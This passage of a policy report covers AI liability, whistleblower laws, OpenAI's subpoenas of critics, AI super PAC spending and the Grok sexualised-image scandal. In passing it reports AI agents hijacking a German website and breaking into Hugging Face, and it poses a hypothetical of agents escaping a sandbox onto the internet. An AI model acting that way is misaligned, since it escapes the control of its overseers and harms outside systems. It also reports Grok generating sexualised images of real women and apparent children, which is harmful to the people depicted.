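The rule for technically complex cases may be the most useful one for AI. If a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, but shows that the disputed element is likely, the court must presume that element. The company can then try to prove otherwise. This would help a family that couldn't explain how a model produced its replies. It might help less in showing why a particular teenager died, because that isn't mainly a technical question.

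Conway's distinction between an app and its ideas could also matter in Europe. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that a chatbot's replies are likewise only information. A family could answer that its complaint is about the software that generates them.

Because the directive doesn't require companies to carry insurance, victims may still go unpaid if a company is insolvent. It also doesn't cover businesses' own losses, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it.

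The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have gone further by making it easier to prove causation in claims based on a company's fault, including claims for discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system can't rely on the new product rules, because discrimination alone doesn't count as damage under them.

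## Employees who speak out

Families and regulators usually learn of a harm because someone outside the company suffered or noticed it. Independent researchers, for example, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website, an incident the company had reportedly known about for months (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). A hijacked website leaves traces that outsiders can find, but when OpenAI's staff advised on 27 June that a worrying test could continue, the only traces were in the company's own records. Outsiders learn of most decisions about training and testing only if the company discloses them, a court or regulator forces it to, or an employee talks.

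### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI could also bar former staff from the occasional sales where they could turn equity into cash. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

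Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause allowing it to. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees it wouldn't enforce them. Never having carried out the threat is a weak defence, because a company doesn't need to carry out such a threat if everyone signs.

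In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, tolerate open disagreement, and let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that trade secrets needed protection.

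A month later, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede such tips. The rule covers private companies like OpenAI too, and the SEC had already fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, for making departing staff waive their rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC rarely comments on what it does with complaints.

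In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy that gives staff an anonymous hotline, prohibits retaliation and recognises their right to go to government agencies. The same month, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people raising safety concerns in public. Since January 2026, California has also required large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the company must give the person who made a report monthly updates. It must also tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. None of these measures allows employees to give confidential material to outsiders.

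### What California protects

Employers in California can normally dismiss people without giving a reason, but whistleblower laws make exceptions. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any industry who tell a superior or a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this protection now covers reports of SB 53 violations. Any employee can therefore report that a large developer broke its published safety framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk.

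SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, and no contract can stop them. LawAI thinks a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes.

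In a retaliation suit, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. This rule matters because motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. But SB 53's extra protection might not have helped her, since her concerns don't obviously involve a catastrophic risk.

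Early drafts of the bill protected all employees, contractors, board members and officers. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final vote, amendments narrowed the protection to safety staff, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. The gap is large because AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate their models and test them with attacks. Staff at outside evaluators such as METR aren't protected either, although the governor's experts had recommended covering third parties.

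The Public Press argued that the law's dense wording makes its protection seem broader than it is. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the problem, because the statute requires reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof. It also protects warnings given before anyone is hurt, which the Public Press wrongly denies when it compares the law with those for other industries. The newspaper is right, though, that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect more people and cover ordinary safety hazards, whereas SB 53 doesn't count a danger to 49 people as catastrophic.

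Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called its protection for reports of lawful but dangerous practices "a very bold new step", but couldn't recall the details of the late amendments. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He argued that if the law protected more people, more might use it unfairly against companies, and that the laboratories' worries about trade secrets were serious. His argument would be stronger if the law protected leaks to the press, because a contractor who reports a danger to the attorney general doesn't make a trade secret public.

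The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. An employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat, because she can claim damages and ask a judge to block the retaliation while the case continues.

### The federal bill and the European channel

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would protect AI workers nationwide who report security flaws, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 victims. Workers could go to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and if the company retaliated, they could win back their jobs and double their lost pay, according to *S. 1792*, an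 entry on the legislation-tracking site LegisLetter.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still in committee in June 2026. Its lead sponsor, Chuck Grassley, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the health and labour committee. The Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups sent the health and labour committee's chairman a letter supporting the bill. That June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

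In the EU, people who work with a model provider can report suspected violations of the AI Act to the AI Office through an anonymous online channel, which opened in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected them from retaliation. The directive also covers contractors, job applicants and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. Unlike SB 53, it can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act, normally within three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but she would depend on American law to protect her job.

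### An engineer outside the safety team

Suppose this engineer designs the interface of a laboratory's chat app. In a shared log, she sees that agents escaped their sandbox during a test and spent several hours on the open internet. Nobody was hurt. The laboratory fixes the flaw without telling anyone outside, and she can't point to a law it broke.

If she tells her manager, California law probably doesn't protect her. SB 53's extra protection is unlikely to apply because she isn't responsible for safety incidents, and section 1102.5 requires a reasonable belief that the company did something illegal. If her manager dismisses her for speaking up, she will struggle to find grounds for a suit.

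The state's Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports from the public, but filing one doesn't protect an employee's job either.

She could improve her chances by reading the company's safety framework first. If the company had promised to investigate every escape and she had good reason to think it hadn't investigated this one, she would be protected in reporting a violation of SB 53 to her manager or the state, even if she turned out to be wrong. It would be harder for her to argue that she had good reason to think the company was required to report the escape, because a state official said in August that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold for reporting.

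California whistleblower law doesn't protect an AI company employee who tells a journalist what she knows, even if she has found a violation. The company could dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, says he knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups either.

Her position would change with her job, her location or the law:

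| Situation | Tells a manager | Tells the government | Tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, safety team | Protected if she reasonably sees a catastrophic danger or a violation | Same, through the attorney general or a federal authority | Not protected |
| New York | Protected if she reasonably sees a substantial and specific danger | Same, but she must normally try to tell her employer first | Not protected |
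| Under the proposed federal act | Protected if the company failed to respond to such a danger | Same | Not protected |
| EU | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Same | Protected as a last resort or in imminent danger |

The escape itself could still fail these tests. If the laboratory has fixed the flaw, it can say that no danger remains, and in Europe it can add that the AI Act exempts testing before release. The engineer could reply that the directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without formally breaking it.

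### The letter and the resignations of 2026

Employees can express an opinion about their industry without revealing anything confidential. By 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The signatories included vice presidents at Meta and Google (WFTV, *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development*, 2026).

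Employees of the biggest AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international mechanism for controlling the pace of AI development if that became necessary, according to a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's coverage, 凤凰网's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026). Headlines such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) made the request sound more drastic than it was. Google responded that it was committed to developing AI safely, while OpenAI and Anthropic didn't comment. A company can't easily dismiss hundreds of people for sharing an opinion, so a mass letter is relatively safe to sign. But a shared opinion gives outsiders little new information about what happened inside any one laboratory.

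Anthropic's lead safeguards researcher left in February, Mission Local reported. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger stayed, but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Altman promised the same access. The staff protests may have contributed to these announcements, but so may the summer's break-ins, which had already led regulators to put pressure on the companies.

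### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had been posting regularly about AI safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

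Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by advocates for whistleblowers, reports that Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which a technical error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Two days before the dismissals, the article adds, OpenAI's president had signed a White House pledge to work with outside evaluators.

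Outsiders can't tell who is right. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has obvious reason to protect. But OpenAI hasn't shown what the researchers shared or whether it did any damage. Even if the researchers' account is accurate, California's whistleblower laws probably don't help them, because METR is a private organisation.

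The dismissals could affect future investigations, whatever the reason for them. Researchers from METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's staff to find records and explain them. An employee who fears dismissal may check every answer with a lawyer or volunteer nothing. The three employees wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. On 31 October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

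### What confidentiality protects

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A description of how a laboratory isolates its agents or stores its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them. Test results may show how to make a weapon, and logs can contain customers' private conversations. A leak can reveal a security flaw before anyone has fixed it. An employee who sees only part of an incident may misunderstand it. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

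These are arguments for limiting what employees disclose and to whom, but they don't justify OpenAI's old exit agreements, which banned criticism even when it contained no secrets. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects people who give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

It is harder to decide what an employee should do if the official does nothing. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. The EU's rule seems a better compromise than California's, because it gives the authorities time to act before it protects a disclosure to the press. Employees must still reasonably believe that what they disclose is necessary to reveal the breach. So an engineer could tell a reporter that her company had ignored a model's escape, but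 she could not justify handing over the model's weights.

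## Pressure on critics and company money in politics

Many of the outside groups that question AI companies are tiny. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking California's reporting law, had one employee in the summer of 2025, its founder Tyler Johnston. On 19 August that year, a man came to his door with a subpoena from OpenAI, a legal demand for his organisation's records, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

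### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable mission. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI alleged that Musk had quit when its leaders refused him control, and had later made it "his project to take down OpenAI".

Lawyers for either side in an American lawsuit can usually subpoena documents from people who have nothing to do with the case without asking a judge first. OpenAI sent such subpoenas to at least seven non-profits, according to the aggregator Particle News. Six had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh, Encode, had filed a brief on Musk's side. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who later criticised the narrow scope of the Hugging Face investigation, received a second subpoena, in his own name.

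OpenAI asked who the groups' donors were and wanted every message that mentioned Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also demanded the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a bill then before California's legislature. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary, points out that earlier reports had made it sound as if the demands concerned only a supposed link with Musk or Zuckerberg.

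Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said several critics had become active after Musk challenged the company's restructuring. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was paying them and whether they had undisclosed backing from competitors. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for some of the requests. OpenAI had accused Musk of campaigning against it, so a secret payment from him to one of its critics would have been useful evidence. But OpenAI could have asked Musk for records of such payments, since he was a party to the case. Also, a campaigner's messages to a legislator about an AI safety bill would probably reveal little about Musk.

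The Midas Project, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation, which was also subpoenaed, all denied taking Musk's money. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI so if it had asked. He also said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena, a refusal that could restrict a small group's speech as effectively as intimidation. No public evidence shows that OpenAI intended this effect, though some of its employees publicly questioned the subpoenas.

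Calvin and Johnston both kept criticising OpenAI after the subpoenas. The subpoenas may have discouraged other people from starting, but this is hard to know because people who decide not to criticise a company rarely say so.

A person who receives a federal subpoena for documents can object in writing, and then doesn't have to hand anything over unless a judge orders it. Calvin said he hadn't turned over any documents and that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's conduct in discovery more generally. That criticism didn't settle whether the subpoenas to the non-profits were proper.

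Precedent gives such groups some protection. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain a civil rights group's membership list, because members might have faced reprisals. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California extended similar protection to campaigners' internal discussions of strategy. That protection would help shield a group's private planning, but probably not its emails to reporters or legislators.

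### Why anti-SLAPP laws may not apply

A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a weak lawsuit that someone brings to burden a critic with legal costs. California has had a law against them since 1992. Under it, the critic can ask the judge to strike the claim by showing that it arises from her speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has some chance of succeeding. If he can't, the judge throws it out and the plaintiff normally pays the critic's legal fees. Discovery usually stops while the judge decides.

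The law covers a "cause of action", a legal claim against someone. OpenAI made no claim against the Midas Project, so Johnston had nothing to strike out. The strength of OpenAI's claims against Musk wouldn't matter either, because a company with a strong case can still send an abusive subpoena. Musk's lawsuit was also in federal court, where judges apply only parts of state anti-SLAPP laws.

Federal rules require lawyers to avoid placing an undue burden on outsiders they subpoena, and a judge can make them pay if they don't. But the recipient first has to hire a lawyer to object. That expense would be trivial for OpenAI, but it may use up the research money of a group with one employee.

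### Two networks of super PACs

AI companies and their investors also spend money to help elect the legislators who will regulate them. They do this mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the main AI groups said they had raised more than $200 million, and that their backers hoped to influence the AI bills before Congress.

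The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists the network's main donors from federal filings. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. The Brockmans gave as individuals, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms.

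Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, writer Molly White's tally of the filings, shows that the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million across 50 races. The network supported candidates from both parties but spent $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act.

The rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the non-profit that runs the network, and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). The company barred the group from spending this money on elections, Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that Anthropic's staff gave about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs, including $1 million from its chief executive,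 Dario Amodei.

Anthropic's condition makes less difference than it seems to, because if its gift pays for Public First Action's staff and lobbying, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's total as of June. The group doesn't have to disclose most of its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs from donors the group wouldn't name, and found this ironic because the group wants AI companies to be more open.

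Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs, but its affiliate Build American AI keeps its donors secret. Leading the Future's spending is harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

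### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The table shows some of their main spending. The figures are Sataua's, except those for the March primaries, which come from Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Republican House primaries, March | At least $500,000 for each of three candidates | None listed | All three won |
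| New York 12th District, Democratic primary, June | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District, House | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint conceded |
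| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future appears to have won its fight in New York, but the primary winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI law as Bores, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). The network hadn't targeted Lasher. Nobody can tell how many votes the attacks on Bores changed, because Public First was also spending heavily to help him, according to Fortune, in what was then the only race where the two AI camps had fought each other.

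A high win rate proves little, because a super PAC can choose races its candidates would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network and the model for Leading the Future. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The combined rate is

(74 + 10) / (74 + 18) = 91 per cent.

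If Fairshake had lost every competitive race, it could still have advertised a win rate of 80 per cent.

The losses are also hard to interpret. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats did well that night, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Singer, Public First's candidate in Florida, was one of them. Party affiliation probably explains these results at least as well as AI does.

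The money may even have hurt some candidates. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which suggests the networks knew their support could be a liability. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

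Super PACs can also influence legislators without changing who wins. A state legislator who saw one network spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill of her own, especially if she noticed that the network didn't target Lasher, who had only co-sponsored the law. But Bores said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI", and NPR found that the advertising mostly raised his profile. Because election results alone can't show a deterrent effect, researchers could look for one by comparing the bills that similar legislators sponsored before and after the campaign.

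### Moving between companies and policy bodies

Companies also hire the people who advise on how to regulate them. After contributing to the Carnegie Endowment's analysis of SB 53, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic and Dean Ball went to OpenAI. Among the other contributors, Michael Chen went to California's Office of Emergency Services and two joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety work.

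These moves can spread useful knowledge. Cuéllar helped lead the expert group whose report became the basis for SB 53, so he can explain the law's aims to Anthropic's staff. The state gains even more from hiring someone who has spent months studying how to run its reporting system, because it has few such people.

The risk is anticipatory deference, in which an adviser softens a recommendation because he hopes a company will hire him later. The company doesn't have to promise him anything, or even know that he is interested. Outsiders can't see this happen, and the adviser may not notice it himself.

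Readers can't tell from Carnegie's author notes whether any contributor went easy on a future employer, or when anyone began talking to a company about a job. They could learn more by comparing drafts from before and after those talks, or by checking whether people who later joined a company had argued for weaker recommendations than their colleagues did.

Companies may also hire people who already agree with them. Ball argued against a central AI regulator in his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, well before he went to OpenAI, so his job there can't have caused that view. But if companies regularly recruit analysts whose views suit them, younger researchers may learn which views lead to well-paid jobs.

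### Who pays the critics

Much of the funding for AI safety comes from a few rich people. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Musk gave that institute $10 million in 2015, so OpenAI's suspicion that he had funded AI campaigners wasn't absurd, but the donation isn't evidence that he funded the Midas Project or Encode.

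Critics say these funders represent a narrow interest of their own. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Some researchers complained that its priorities drew Washington's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so they could profit if regulation favoured the company.

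Anthropic faces a similar charge. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that some lawmakers see its safety campaign as an attempt to shut out rivals, and quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Anthropic has replied to such criticism by pointing to its support for SB 53, whose heavier duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This is a good answer about start-ups but a less complete one about large rivals, because a rule can still favour the company that can comply most cheaply.

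The safety groups' main defence is that the industry has far more money and that somebody has to oppose it. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to Public First, told Transformer that Leading the Future had motivated him to give. He said Public First Action's use of anonymous donations "seems pretty standard". Such donations are standard in American politics, but that is a weak defence for a group that lists transparency among its main aims.

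A better test is whether a group asks for policies that would hurt its funders. The Future of Life Institute has called for a halt to superintelligence research, which would hurt Anthropic along with its competitors, so Tallinn's investment does not explain that demand well. A group that supported only the rules its donors' companies already followed would deserve more suspicion.

### Remedies and the free-speech objection

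The DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats have proposed in Congress since 2010, would make groups that spend on elections name their large donors. It would probably reveal who gave much of Public First Action's money. The Supreme Court has generally accepted disclosure rules for election spending, but in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) it struck down California's demand that all charities reveal their major donors to the attorney general. Anonymity can protect donors to an unpopular cause. A public register that covers every group also differs from a subpoena that gives one company a list of its critics' donors.

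Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between certain jobs. Federal and California law both restrict some former officials from lobbying their old agencies for a year, but neither covers a think-tank researcher who joins an AI company. A long ban might deter experts from policy work altogether. As a less burdensome step, a think tank could require its researchers to declare when they begin job talks and to stop working on anything that affects the company.

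Fee-shifting would make a company pay a critic's legal costs if a judge rejected its subpoena. California already does this in some cases where someone tries to unmask an anonymous internet speaker for a lawsuit in another state. Extending this rule would deter careless demands without protecting a group that really was hiding a rival's money, because the company would owe nothing if the judge upheld its request. The critic would still have to pay a lawyer until the judge ruled. Small groups could share that cost through a legal defence fund, much as journalists get free help from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. But the few philanthropists who already fund these groups might also be the ones paying for the defence fund, which would make the groups even more dependent on them.

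Spending limits would address the super PACs more directly. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) calculates that crypto, AI, Big Tech and online betting companies supplied $294 million of the $517 million that corporations reported spending on federal elections this cycle. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that limiting what people spend on political speech limits the speech itself, and in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) it applied the same reasoning to corporations' independent spending. Maine voters approved a $5,000 limit on donations to super PACs in 2024, but a federal judge blocked it in 2025.

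People who share the Court's view worry that politicians would use such limits to protect themselves from challengers, who often need to spend heavily to become known. Supporters of limits reply that a few donors can drown out everyone else, and that legislators may come to fear those donors more than they fear voters. Any limit would have to apply to both sides. In New York, it would have prevented most of the $15 million that Public First spent supporting Bores, as well as the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him.

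## Who owns and funds the places where AI is debated

People also form their views of AI on social networks, in newspapers, at universities and increasingly by asking a chatbot. AI companies own or help fund some of each. The clearest case is X, formerly Twitter, because the company that owns it also makes the chatbot Grok. Users can tag Grok in a post on X, and it replies in public.

### One owner for X and Grok

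Elon Musk bought Twitter, which he later renamed X, for $44 billion in October 2022 and founded xAI, Grok's developer, the following March. In 2025 xAI bought X, and both came under one holding company. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes that company as burdened with billions of dollars in debt. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over the holding company in February 2026. SpaceX listed on the stock market on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). It has since renamed the AI business twice, most recently as SpaceXSI.

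The new shareholders got little control. SpaceX's prospectus, *S-1/A*, states that Musk can elect most of the board as long as he holds a majority of the votes in one class of shares. Nasdaq exempts such a "controlled company" from its rule that most directors must be independent.

Musk had already shown that an owner can influence discussion on a platform. In December 2022 Twitter suspended several journalists who had covered an account that tracked his private jet. Two months later the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had greatly increased the reach of his posts after one of them drew fewer views than President Biden's. There is no public evidence that X hid criticism of Grok in 2026, and a lot of that criticism spread on X. But to check, an outsider would need X's data on which posts it recommended and to whom.

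### How the Grok images came to light

In late December 2025, many users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis, transparent clothes or sexual poses. Grok posted the results as public replies, so journalists could count them. Reuters found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis in a ten-minute period on 2 January.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had produced on X over 11 days. It judged about 13,000 of them to be sexualised, which implies roughly 3 million in total. In 101 of them, the person appeared to be a child. Scaled up, that gives

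101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and sampling error alone leaves a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, though even 19,000 is a very large number for 11 days. Some sexualised images of children may also not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

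Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). His statement is consistent with the count, because an image can be sexualised without nudity. It is harder to reconcile with the findings of AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that recovered 800 pieces of content from Grok's separate website and app. Almost a tenth were photorealistic and showed very young people in sexual acts.

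On 9 January X limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers. Everyone else could still make the same edits with a button on X or in the separate app, so the images continued but became harder to count. Five days later xAI announced that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing on X. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented.

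### What the regulators achieved

| Where | What the authorities did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines | Blocked Grok in January | All restored access by 1 February |
| Canada | Privacy commissioner investigated | Found in June that Grok had broken privacy law |
| France | Searched X's Paris offices in February | Musk ignored a summons in April |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January | No finding by its October update |
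| European Union | Commission opened an investigation on 26 January | Undecided on 3 December |

The three Asian governments acted fastest, but they gave up their leverage within weeks. At least two lifted their blocks after the company announced or promised new safeguards, and people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to block a site. It can also gather evidence without relying on X. In February and March its researchers tested X and Grok with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that some accounts could see pornography without proving the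 user's age. X fixed this. In October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

British law also has a gap. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but generally not images a chatbot makes for one person. So Ofcom could investigate X for spreading the images, but not the separate Grok service for creating illegal ones.

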